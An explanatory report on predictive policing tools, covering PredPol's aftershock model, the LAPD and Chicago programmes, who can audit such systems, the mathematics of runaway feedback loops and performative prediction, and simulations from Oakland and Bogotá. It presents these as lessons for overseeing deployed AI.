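# Lessons from predictive policing audits for overseeing high-stakes deployed AI

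## What police prediction tools do, and who can check them

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts from past data to decide which places or people police should give attention to. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), a US government research agency, describes the field as including forecasts about places, people, groups and incidents. Police analysts had mapped crime for decades before the term existed. It caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), promoted the idea together with federal officials. The NIJ funded seven agencies to develop models in 2009 and backed working systems in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026).

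Police forces have used prediction software for about fifteen years. Mathematicians have analysed it, official inspectors have examined its logs, journalists have reconstructed it from whatever data they could get, and people affected by it have gone to court over it. Few other algorithms in public use have been scrutinised by so many different groups, which is why the record interests people who now have to oversee far more capable AI systems.

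### Places, people and alerts

A place-based tool ranks locations by how much crime it forecasts there. The best known is PredPol, which its vendor later renamed Geolitica. The LAPD first used it in the Foothill area in 2011. PredPol divides a city into squares roughly the size of a block and produces a short daily list of those officers should visit when they have time.

A person-based tool scores or lists individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ended in 2019, scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting. Upturn (2017), a research and advocacy group, pointed out that the score did not separate likely victims from likely attackers.

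An alert tool is a surveillance system that prompts police to act now. A gunshot detector such as ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones. Software picks out bangs that resemble gunfire, works out their location from when the sound reached each microphone, and sends the location to police. Face recognition and automatic flagging of vehicles are also alert tools. Alerts are not strictly forecasts, because they concern something that has supposedly already happened. But officers act on both in much the same way, going somewhere or approaching someone because of a statistical guess. An inspector can check a single gunshot alert by asking whether there was a shot, but a forecast that a block has a 2 per cent chance of a burglary tonight can only be checked together with many other forecasts.

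### From a record to a patrol and back

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how the LAPD used the model behind PredPol in trials between 2011 and 2013. If a resident of the Southwest division reported a break-in, an officer entered the report in the department's records system. Within the hour, software on that system's server sent the address, date, time and type of crime to the forecasting system, which converted the address to map coordinates. At four the next morning, the forecasting system re-estimated its model from the previous 365 days of reports and scored every 150-by-150-metre box in the division. It mapped the twenty highest-scoring boxes for each twelve-hour shift. A commander handed out printed maps at roll call and asked officers to use their spare time to "get in the box".

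Officers decide what to do there. They may drive through, chat to a shopkeeper, stop a driver or make an arrest. If an officer sees somebody breaking into a car, the report goes into the same records system and counts towards the next map, at four the next morning. *Predictive Policing*, a 2013 guide for police departments by the research organisation RAND, shows this as a cycle of four steps: collect data, analyse it, send police, and see how offenders respond. Their response changes the data for the next round.

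Not every police record feeds back into the predictions. In the Los Angeles trials, the model used only data on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, so a drug arrest inside a box would not have affected later maps.

Person-based tools have a shorter feedback loop. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes the points system of the LAPD's Chronic Offender Program. Each participating area kept a list of at least twelve people, and analysts added one point for every "quality police contact" a person had in the past two years. Department staff explained that this meant a card filled in after an officer questioned someone in the street, where the underlying incident involved a gun. More points moved a person up the list, and officers received bulletins about the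 people at the top to guide whom they sought out. The card from one stop could therefore add a point that led to another stop.

### The PredPol model, term by term

The model comes from seismology, where large earthquakes raise the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while. For a given box, the expected number of crimes per day at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ θ · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over past incidents in that box and tᵢ is the time of incident i.

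The first term, μ, is the background rate. It is constant over time, differs from box to box, and stands for whatever makes a place chronically prone to crime. The model infers μ from the incidents alone, with no data on those causes.

The sum is the aftershock part. Each past incident adds a boost that is largest at first and then fades at a rate set by ω. Over all future time, the boost from one incident adds up to θ, so θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off. It has to stay below 1, or the chain of aftershocks would never die out.

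Nobody can observe which burglary led to which, so the software estimates the parameters iteratively. It starts with initial values of μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate, for every past incident, the probability that it came from the background and the probability that it followed from each earlier incident in the box. It then uses those probabilities to improve the parameter values, and repeats the process until they settle.

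In an invented example with two boxes, let θ = 0.2, so that one crime in five triggers another, and ω = 0.05 per day, so that the boost from each crime halves in about two weeks. Each crime adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the daily rate at the moment it happens. Box A is usually quiet but had break-ins one day ago and eight days ago. Box B has three times A's background rate but has had no crime for sixty days.

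| | Background | Boost today | Rate today | Rate in two weeks, if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.005 | 0.0095 + 0.0067 | 0.0212 | 0.0131 |
| Box B | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.0155 | 0.0152 |

Box A outranks Box B today. Two weeks later the order has flipped.

Even at its peak, Box A's predicted rate is only one crime every 47 days, and real boxes have similar rates. In the Foothill trial, 22 of the target crimes fell inside the model's boxes over 62 days with twenty boxes a day, or one for every 56 days that a box was on the map. Real lists also change less from day to day than the example might suggest. In Southwest, 97 per cent of one day's boxes came up again the next day, and 62 per cent were still there after thirty days. For boxes that a human analyst picked, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. The chronic background seems to largely determine which boxes the model chooses,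 and officers following the map go back to largely the same blocks for weeks.

The formula has no term for race, income or any named individual, which many police departments count in its favour. It also has no term for where police have been. Mohler and colleagues mention that police may interrupt a chain of aftershock crimes and that the model does not account for this. The model does not distinguish incidents that victims phoned in from those that officers happened to see.

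### Why the records are not the crimes

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) start from that last omission in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They divide police records into reported incidents, which members of the public told the police about, and discovered incidents, which were recorded because an officer was present to see them. PredPol learns from both and, as they put it, forecasts where incidents will be reported or discovered, which may not be where crime happens.

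The amount of crime police discover depends directly on where they patrol. If two neighbourhoods have identical crime, and officers spend nine days out of ten in one and the tenth day in the other, they will discover about nine times as much crime in the first. A model that treats those counts as crime rates will send officers back to the first neighbourhood, and under certain assumptions the error in its estimates provably never goes away.

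Reported incidents avoid that problem but have gaps of their own. Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and they concede that their remedy may fail once this variation is taken into account. RAND also warned that a cluster of burglaries between seven and eight in the morning may reflect when shopkeepers arrive and find the damage, not when the burglaries happened.

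How much feedback matters depends on the crime. Owners of stolen cars have a strong reason to call the police, if only to claim insurance. Hardly anyone reports buying drugs, so drug records largely reflect police activity. By 2019 the LAPD used PredPol only for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles, where feedback is least concerning. Evidence that a model goes badly wrong on drug arrests reveals a real defect in the method, but does not show that the Los Angeles deployment suffered from it to the same degree.

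Person-based tools raise a further problem because many count arrests. An arrest in the United States requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than the one for conviction, and prosecutors drop many cases. From 2017, the Chronic Offender Program gave five points for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years, regardless of the case's outcome. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* dataset also consists of arrest data, from August 2012 to July 2016. If officers arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, people who have behaved the same way will receive different scores.

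### Who can look, and at what

An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria by someone other than the people who run it. Much of the early evidence on these tools does not meet that definition. Police forces have the crime records, dispatch logs and location data from their cars, so they could check a good deal themselves, but very few of the practitioners RAND interviewed had evaluated either their predictions or what they did about them. Vendors have the code, but they also have a commercial interest in the result. The 2015 trial paper had co-authors from the LAPD and Kent Police, and two of its academic authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol. They randomised which days used the algorithm and did not tell officers which days those were, which made the results much more credible, but the tool was still being tested by people who had built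 it or used it.

An inspector general is an official watchdog inside government with a right to see an agency's records. In August 2018, the Los Angeles police commission told the city's inspector general to review the programmes. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* recounts that a campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, had published a critical report that May and asked for a review. The inspectors got access to every database connected with the programmes and downloaded a month of patrol visits from PredPol's own site. But the department had no rule for keeping its bulletins on chronic offenders, and many no longer existed. The inspectors' work on PredPol covered patrol time and visits, and they did not test the forecasts.

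Hired evaluators, such as RAND in Chicago and Shreveport, can watch a programme from inside, within whatever terms the funder and the police agree.

Journalists and independent researchers mostly have to work without permission, so they conduct outsider audits. Chicago's police declined to publish the variables behind their list, saying the technology was proprietary, according to a New York Times report quoted in Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* In 2017, after a legal fight with the Chicago Sun-Times, the police released scores for 398,684 people, with the names removed.

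DNAinfo (2017), a local news site, reported that the file contained sex, race, age group, some geographic information, and counts of arrests and of gun and drug offences. A reporter could use it to count who had high scores, but not to find a scored person and ask what had happened afterwards.

When researchers rebuild a tool from its published description, the product may also have changed since that description was written. Mohler and colleagues fitted their model to 365 days of data, and Ensign and colleagues used 180 days when they simulated PredPol, while the inspectors in Los Angeles described software that analysed ten years. A flaw in the published formula may well carry over to the product, but someone with access to the product has to confirm it.

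Courts can order a police force or vendor to hand over information it has refused to give anyone else, but only after someone brings a case. The judge then rules on a point of law, which may have little to do with whether the forecasts are any good.

### Accurate, fair, helpful, used as intended

People who argue about whether predictive policing "works" are often answering different questions.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure, at least against the records. In Southwest, on days when officers did not have the model's map, its boxes contained 4.7 per cent of the target crimes. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1 per cent on comparable days, and random boxes would have contained about 1 per cent. Such figures mean little without the area covered. RAND gives the example of an analyst who predicts every crime by declaring the whole city a hot spot, which is useless. A common correction divides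 the share of crime inside the boxes by the share of land they cover. The whole-city forecast then scores 1, and the model in Southwest, whose boxes covered 1.32 per cent of the land, scores about 3.5.

A forecast can do well on that measure and still be unfair. If the records overstate crime in one neighbourhood, a model that reproduces the overstatement will look accurate because it is tested against the same records. People can also disagree about what a fair share of policing is. Ensign and colleagues aim for an area with a tenth of the crime to get a tenth of the police. PredPol's list instead has a cutoff, so police are sent to the twentieth box but not the twenty-first.

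Finding out whether acting on a forecast helps requires a comparison that shows what would have happened otherwise. Good patrols can even make a forecast look less accurate by preventing the crimes it predicted. In Southwest, the model's hit rate was 3.9 per cent on days when officers had its map and 4.7 per cent on days when they did not. Patrols that deter crime would produce a gap in that direction, but the rates are based on 38 and 46 correctly predicted crimes, so the gap could easily be chance.

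Problems can also come from how officers and managers use the output. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* listed unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls among its concerns. Better statistics would not have fixed the last two. In the Los Angeles trials, officers logged an average of 20 minutes per visit to a box. In January 2019, the vendor's automatic vehicle tracking showed that 74 per cent of visits lasted less than a minute. The two methods count differently, since tracking includes every car that drives through a box. But the department's own figures were no more reliable. For the Devonshire area, one system showed 3,877 hours of PredPol patrol in a year and another showed 901. The Office of the Inspector General in Los Angeles decided against comparing patrol time with crime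 area by area.

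## The mathematics of a system that learns from its own patrols

Feedback is hard to study in the field because nobody knows the true crime rates, which police records may be drifting away from. Ensign and colleagues avoid this problem by using a mathematical model in which they set the true rates and then work out whether the system finds them.

### Two areas and one officer

In a simple model of this system, an urn holds one ball for each crime on record, red for area A and black for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. An area with 70 per cent of the records therefore gets about 70 per cent of the patrols, and it gains new records only on days when the officer is there.

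This set-up generously assumes that officers discover crime at exactly the true rate wherever they go, with no bias in whom they stop or what they write down.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The urn is then a slowed-down version of one that Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of contagion. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund 2010) recounts this history. The share of red balls settles at a random value that follows the distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The probability density at a share x between 0 and 1 is proportional to x^(n_r − 1) · (1 − x)^(n_b − 1). If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely, so area A is as likely to end up with about 5 per cent of the patrols as with about 50. If it starts with ten of each, about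 two-thirds of runs end between 39 and 61 per cent.

The crime rate does not appear in Beta(n_r, n_b), so the starting records and luck determine the outcome. The longer the history, the less luck matters and the closer the outcome stays to the starting split. For the two busiest areas of Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues start with 609 and 379 past incidents, from data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. If those two areas had equal crime, the first area's share of the urn would nearly always settle within about three percentage points of 62 per cent. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a fair coin each morning would eventually collect records showing this equality.

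Now let the rates differ. Renlund's theorem covers urns of this general kind, and it works by finding the direction in which the share drifts on average. If x is area A's share of the balls, the drift is

f(x) = −(λ_B − λ_A) · x · (1 − x)

and the expected change in x per visit is roughly f(x) divided by the number of balls in the urn. If area B has more crime, f is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps falling and its only possible resting place is zero. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent. Area A has 48 per cent of the crime, and in the long run it gets none of the patrols, with probability 1.

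Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the police want. Renlund came to these urns through models of learning, in which a learner tries two actions and adds a ball for an action each time it succeeds. A learner that ends up always choosing the better action has done well. Similarly, a police force that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible should send everyone to area B, provided the eleventh patrol there finds as much as the first. Ensign and colleagues instead want patrols in proportion to crime. They argue that if a city had exactly enough officers to stop all its crime, a proportional deployment would stop it all. That is a rather special case, and people could reasonably prefer some other rule. But whichever rule they prefer, the records no longer provide a usable estimate of crime in area A.

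### How long the drift takes

A result that holds "with probability 1" describes what happens as the number of visits approaches infinity. The paper gives no timescale for the 10 and 11 per cent example, so the estimates below are this report's own calculations from the paper's model.

On the average path, the red balls grow in proportion to 0.10 · n_A and the black balls in proportion to 0.11 · n_B. Dividing one by the other gives

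dn_B / dn_A = 1.1 · n_B / n_A

so n_B grows as n_A to the power 1.1. From ten balls each, n_B/10 = (n_A/10)^1.1. Area B has a 60 per cent share when n_B is 1.5 times n_A, which requires (n_A/10)^0.1 = 1.5, or n_A = 10 × 1.5^10 ≈ 577 and n_B ≈ 865. Finding 567 new crimes in area A at one per ten visits takes about 5,670 visits, and finding 855 in area B takes about 7,770. The total is roughly 13,400 visits. That is 37 years at one visit a day, or a little over four months at 100 a day.

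Larger shares take far longer, unless the crime rates are far apart:

| Area B's share of patrols | Visits needed, rates 10% and 11% | Visits needed, rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13,400 | 113 |
| 75% | 22 million | 600 |
| 90% | 3.2 trillion | 4,800 |

At 100 visits a day, reaching the 90 per cent share would take 48 days if area B had twice the crime of area A, and about 88 million years if it had a tenth more. No police force will ever see the runaway at the example's rates of 10 and 11 per cent, but it is a practical danger where crime rates differ a lot.

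Individual runs also scatter around the average path. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the exact theorem that the ratio of one count to the matching power of the other converges to a finite but random value, so the effect of early luck never disappears. Starting from ten balls each, area A would still be getting more patrols than area B after 13,400 visits in roughly one run in five, even though A has less crime.

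The usual proof leaves out these waiting times because it counts only the visits on which the officer discovers something. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), which places the policing model within a general theory of such urns, treats this way of counting time as essential to the result. Counting this way does not affect where the urn ends up, but it greatly affects the measured time to get there.

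Two features of real systems speed up the drift. The first is limited memory. In their urn simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of vanishing each day, to imitate the way PredPol discards old data. They used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for Oakland's two busiest areas and ran the urn 1,000 times over 1,000 days. It converged on sending every patrol to the busier area. They report similar results when no balls vanish, though presumably over a longer run. On the average path, an urn that keeps every ball would send only about 70 per cent of patrols to the busier area by day 1,000, while one that loses balls would send more than 90 per cent. Removing balls keeps the total small, so each new discovery shifts the shares more. The ten years of data in the Los Angeles software should therefore have slowed any drift, but also preserved old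 patrol patterns for longer.

The other feature is a cutoff. The urn model sends patrols in proportion to the records, whereas a daily list of twenty boxes sends them only to the top of the ranking. Suppose one officer covers two areas, and only the crimes that officer discovers are recorded. An officer who always went to the area with more records would never leave it, even if the other area had more crime. Pemantle describes the cases in between, in models that the economist W. Brian Arthur used to explain how one technology drives out another. If the chance of being chosen rises more than proportionally with past success, one side eventually takes everything, even when the two are equally good. Early chance events decide which side wins, and it can be the worse one.

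### Adding calls from the public

Most real systems also learn from reported incidents, which come in from both areas wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues weight reported incidents by w_r and discovered incidents by w_d, where w_r + w_d = 1. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime in each area, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report it. A day's patrol in area A adds w_d·d_A + w_r·r_A to A's records and w_r·r_B to B's. A day's patrol in B adds w_r·r_A to A's records and w_d·d_B + w_r·r_B to B's.

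Two abbreviations keep the result short. R = w_r(r_A + r_B) is the total weight of reports per day, and Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) is the weighted gap in discoveries. The share of patrols that area A gets in the long run is

x* = ν − √(ν² − w_r·r_A / Δ), where ν = 1/2 + R / (2Δ)

The minus sign before the root is correct when area A has the lower discovery rate, a condition the paper leaves out. If A has the higher rate, the simplest fix is to swap the labels.

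For Oakland's two busiest areas, with equal weights, A is the quieter one (d_A = r_A = 2.82) and B is the busier one (d_B = r_B = 3.69). Then R = 0.5 × 6.51 = 3.255 and Δ = 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.435, which gives ν = 4.241. The term under the root is 17.989 − 3.241 = 14.748, its root is 3.840, and x* = 0.401. The busier area therefore settles at 59.9 per cent of patrols, while its true share of the crime is 3.69/6.51, or 56.7 per cent.

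The system stays at this split because the new records reproduce it. With 59.9 per cent of patrols, the busier area generates 1.845 weighted reports and 0.599 × 1.845 = 1.105 weighted discoveries a day, for a total of 2.95 weighted records. The quieter area generates 1.975. The busier area's share of the new records is therefore 2.95/4.925, or 59.9 per cent. An inspector who compared the forecast with the following month's records would find almost perfect agreement.

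An error of three points is modest, since it would put three of 100 patrol officers in the wrong place. But the error grows quickly as discovered incidents get more weight. The busier area gets 57.0 per cent of patrols when discovered incidents have a weight of 10 per cent, 77.6 per cent when they have a weight of 90 per cent, and every patrol when the system uses nothing else. A system that forecasts car theft is near the harmless end of that range, and one that forecasts drug offences is near the other. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports from the public weaken the loop without removing it. How much they weaken it depends on the ratio of reported to discovered incidents, which a police force could calculate from its own records if it recorded the two separately.

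### Throwing records away on purpose

To repair the system, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records of crimes that police discover in proportion to how often they visit the area. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in area A and 10 per cent in area B, the system should discard 90 per cent of these records from A and 10 per cent from B.

If two areas have the same crime rate of 10 per cent, and 900 of 1,000 visits go to area A, officers find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After records are discarded, about 9 remain from each area, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. In general, if p is the share of visits that go to A, the chance of adding a record on a given day becomes p · λ_A · (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) · λ_B · p for B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however uneven the patrols have been.

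Survey statisticians have done much the same since 1952, when Horvitz and Thompson published an estimator for samples in which some people are more likely to be picked than others. It weights each observation by one divided by its chance of selection. In the example, the 90 crimes from area A would count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 from area B as 10/0.1 = 100. Weighting avoids throwing away 82 of the 100 records, but each crime found in the seldom-visited area B counts as 10, so a chance discovery there can change the estimate substantially.

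Reported incidents do not need to be discarded, because they arrive regardless of where the officer went. In the combined urn, Ensign and colleagues instead give more weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit, to compensate for incidents the officer would have discovered there.

None of this requires seeing inside the software. Ensign and colleagues treated PredPol as a black box that takes in incident records and outputs a predicted rate for each area. They chose each day's patrol at random in proportion to the predicted rates, then filtered the training data by admitting each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other area's share of the total predicted rate. In 300 simulated years per comparison, ordinary PredPol varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right split. With the filter, its predictions fluctuated around the correct value but remained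 noisy. A police force could therefore add the filter without the vendor's help or consent.

Weighting the records would require knowing which are discovered and which are reported, and how often officers really went to each area. Police forces often lack this information, and in Los Angeles, conflicting patrol totals left the frequency of visits unclear. If errors in the patrol figures are larger in some areas than in others, the weights will be distorted too.

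The method also fails in areas that police never visit, since the weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no records to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a related problem, evaluating an algorithm when outcomes are visible only for selected cases. One general requirement is strict overlap, which means that every type of case has some real chance of selection. A list that always stops at the twentieth box violates this requirement for any box that never makes the list. The obvious remedy is to send some patrols to places picked at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same choice for insurers, who can either investigate only the most suspicious-looking claims or add some randomness to the selection to learn about the rest.

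The other requirement in the work on selective labels is that, among cases with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. Patrols may well fail this requirement too, because an officer who enters a street on a tip is more likely to find something there than one would expect from the number of visits.

Differences in discovery are even harder to deal with. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but officers notice 60 per cent of it in one, where people live and trade on the street, and 30 per cent in the other, where most of it happens indoors. The repair corrects only for the number of visits, so the system would settle on sending two-thirds of its patrols to the first area. More careful discarding would only make it reach that split more reliably. Uneven reporting by residents skews patrols in the same way. Correcting for either requires a measure of crime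 that does not come from the police, such as a survey of victims.

### When repeated retraining settles

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police record but not how many occur. Police forces hope that patrols also deter crime, and deterrence would be a second way for a forecast to change its own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Its examples include crime forecasts, traffic forecasts and credit scores.

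Write m for the settings of a model and D(m) for the distribution of the data that arrive while the model with those settings is in use. Retraining means choosing the settings that would have had the smallest average error on data from D(m), putting them to use, and repeating. A model is stable if retraining on the data it generates gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

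ε < γ / β

The first quantity, ε, measures how strongly the model affects the data. If the model's settings change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured by the earth mover's distance. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were heaps of soil. In policing, ε is large if a small change in the forecast redirects many patrols and those patrols greatly change the records.

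The other two, γ and β, describe the loss, which is the error measure that training minimises. The loss has to curve upwards around its lowest point at least as sharply as γ, so a large γ means each dataset has one clearly best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change a little. If β is large, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

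When any two models are each retrained on the data they generate, the distance between them becomes at most εβ/γ times what it was. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to at most about a thousandth of its original size. At 0.9 this takes 66 rounds, and at 1 or above convergence is no longer guaranteed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee also fails if any one of the assumptions does. Retraining can still converge in that case, but Perdomo and colleagues construct examples in which it does not.

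One of their cases resembles a patrol list. Suppose a forecast of one half or more makes the outcome 0, and a lower forecast makes it 1. In a police version, patrols would deter all crime in a box while it was on the list, and crime would return as soon as the box dropped off. A high forecast brings patrols and no crime, so retraining produces a low forecast. That removes the patrols, crime comes back, and retraining produces a high forecast again. The model flips forever because a tiny change in the forecast at the cutoff has a large effect, which no finite ε can describe.

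Reports from the public help the loop to settle. In the Oakland example with equal weights, suppose a system starts with 90 per cent of its patrols in the busier area and retrains each time on fresh records only. That share falls to 69 per cent, then 63, then 61, closing about two-thirds of the remaining distance to 59.9 each round. With discoveries alone and equal crime rates, the system keeps whatever share it started with. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a more general result. If the model does not affect a fraction of at least α of the data, the factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. A loop with a factor of 1.5 has no guarantee of settling, but if 40 per cent of its data came from a source that the model could not influence, the factor would fall to 0.9 and the loop would be guaranteed to settle.

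Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the limit on ε by no longer requiring a single stable model. They show that if a learning method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data, picking at random among all the versions it has produced is stable, however strongly the predictions shape the data. In the flip-flopping example, a random choice between a forecast just above the cutoff and one just below it would be stable. A single stable model may not exist, and finding one that does can be computationally intractable.

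Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean a model that has to keep changing because it never fits the latest data. Ensign and colleagues use the phrase for estimates that drift away from the truth and stay there, so the conclusion does not rebut theirs. The urn that sends every patrol to area B is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense, because every new record comes from area B and retraining changes nothing.

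### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones, which have the smallest error when each model is tested on the data it produces. In their biased-coin example, a feature X is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts a probability of ½ + mX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εmX, so a higher forecast raises the true probability. The model is stable at m = μ/(1 − ε) and optimal at m = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, these values are 0.25 and 0.33.

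At the stable setting the forecasts are exactly right. When X is +1, the model forecasts 75 per cent and the event happens 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent without any forecast. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent and the event happens 77 per cent of the time. Its exaggerated forecasts make the outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers its average error. Neither setting looks like a good target for policing, where a model can reduce its error by making crime records more concentrated without helping anyone.

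If feedback is weak enough, stable and optimal models lie close together, and Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this limit can be too loose to be useful. In its example, a model with setting m produces data equal to εm, and its loss on a data point z is −βmz + (γ/2)m². Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. Each retraining multiplies m by 0.75, so the model converges to m = 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is (0.5 − 0.75)m² = −0.25m², which is highest at m = 0. Retraining meets the condition for convergence and reliably leads to the worst model available. The paper compares a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense elsewhere.

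This is a problem for anyone who audits a system by checking its forecasts against what happened next. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasts can match average outcomes in every group tested and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. An auditor who saw only the data might conclude that the model was an excellent predictor with no influence on events. To discover that this conclusion is wrong, the auditor needs data from a time or place where the model was not guiding decisions.

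A more hopeful result came in July 2026. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome in each area is a sum, s + b × forecast, where s is a part that does not depend on the model and b is the strength of the feedback. A negative b would describe patrols that deter crime. If training includes a penalty δ on large forecasts, each round of retraining gives

new forecast = (s + b × old forecast) / (1 + δ)

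which converges to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore tame feedback of any strength. Suppose b = 3 and δ = 6, and the underlying levels in two areas are 2 and 1. The forecasts settle at 0.5 and 0.25. Both levels are wrong but their ratio is right, and the ratio is all that a police force needs in order to divide up its patrols.

The result depends on b being the same everywhere. If two areas both have an underlying level of 1, but b is 3 in one and 5 in the other, the same penalty gives forecasts of 0.25 and 0.5, and the area where patrols generate more records appears to have twice the crime. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences but do not remove the distortion. The theorem also requires that s be above zero and that every kind of case keep appearing in the data. The urn with only discovered crimes fails the first condition because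 an area without patrols produces no records. Car theft, which victims usually report, fits the assumptions much better.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive versions of a model. Suppose an area's forecast goes from 10 to 16 to 19.6, with no penalty in the training. The changes are 6 and 3.6, and their ratio gives b = 0.6. The part that does not depend on the model is then 16 − 0.6 × 10 = 10, and the forecasts are converging to 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25. An auditor could work this out before the loop settles and without seeing the code, as long as someone had kept all three sets of forecasts. The calculation assumes that neither the underlying crime rate nor the strength of the feedback changed between versions. If either did, the ratio of the changes does not give b.

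## Simulations with real city data

The urn proof uses only two areas with invented crime rates. Other researchers have run forecasting models on records, maps and surveys from real cities to find out how large the distortion could get and which neighbourhoods it would affect.

### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. To estimate drug use independently of police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents whose demographics match the census. This gave them an estimated number of drug users for each grid square. The estimated users were spread across the city, roughly in line with population density. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income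 areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

The algorithm then produced a forecast for every day of 2011, and Lum and Isaac counted how often it flagged each square. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

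That result involves no feedback, because the forecasts did not change the records. The forecasts reproduced a skew already in the police data. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted squares grew. This feedback is much weaker than in the urn model, because it can inflate a square's records by at most a fifth, whereas an area without patrols in the urn model gets no new records at all.

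The Markup (2021), a news outlet, pointed out that the study did not use any forecasts PredPol had issued. PredPol says that it does not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights data group that hosts the study (HRDAG), Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide a separate measure to check police records against. Another objection is that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is the wrong baseline. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the records concerned possession. Street dealing could explain some of the clustering in the remaining third or so, but hardly a 200-fold difference.

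Lum also says that any reasonable model would have made very similar forecasts from this data. The Oakland study is therefore better evidence about drug records than about PredPol.

### Victims who do not report crime in Bogotá

Vendors have answered that their tools learn from victims' reports, not arrests, which is a fair point for most crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024) puts the share of crimes known to police that victims and witnesses report at around 80 per cent, and the share that police on the scene report at about 6 per cent.

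*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested what happens when a model learns only from victims' reports. It used a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, in which about 10,000 people across 19 districts said whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, between 13 and 33 per cent of victims had. In Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, 18 per cent of residents had been victims, and 13 per cent of those had reported it. In Kennedy, a working- and lower-class district, 13 per cent had been victims, and 28 per cent of those had reported it. Kennedy therefore had fewer victims per 1,000 residents than Usaquén (130 against 180) but more reports (36 against 23).

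Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes with a formula much like PredPol's, scaled them to each district's victim rate, and randomly deleted some to match the district's reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each model selected 50 one-kilometre squares a day, about 5.7 per cent of the city, for 189 days. The team repeated the whole process 50 times. The models had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes, so poor fit cannot explain much of the error.

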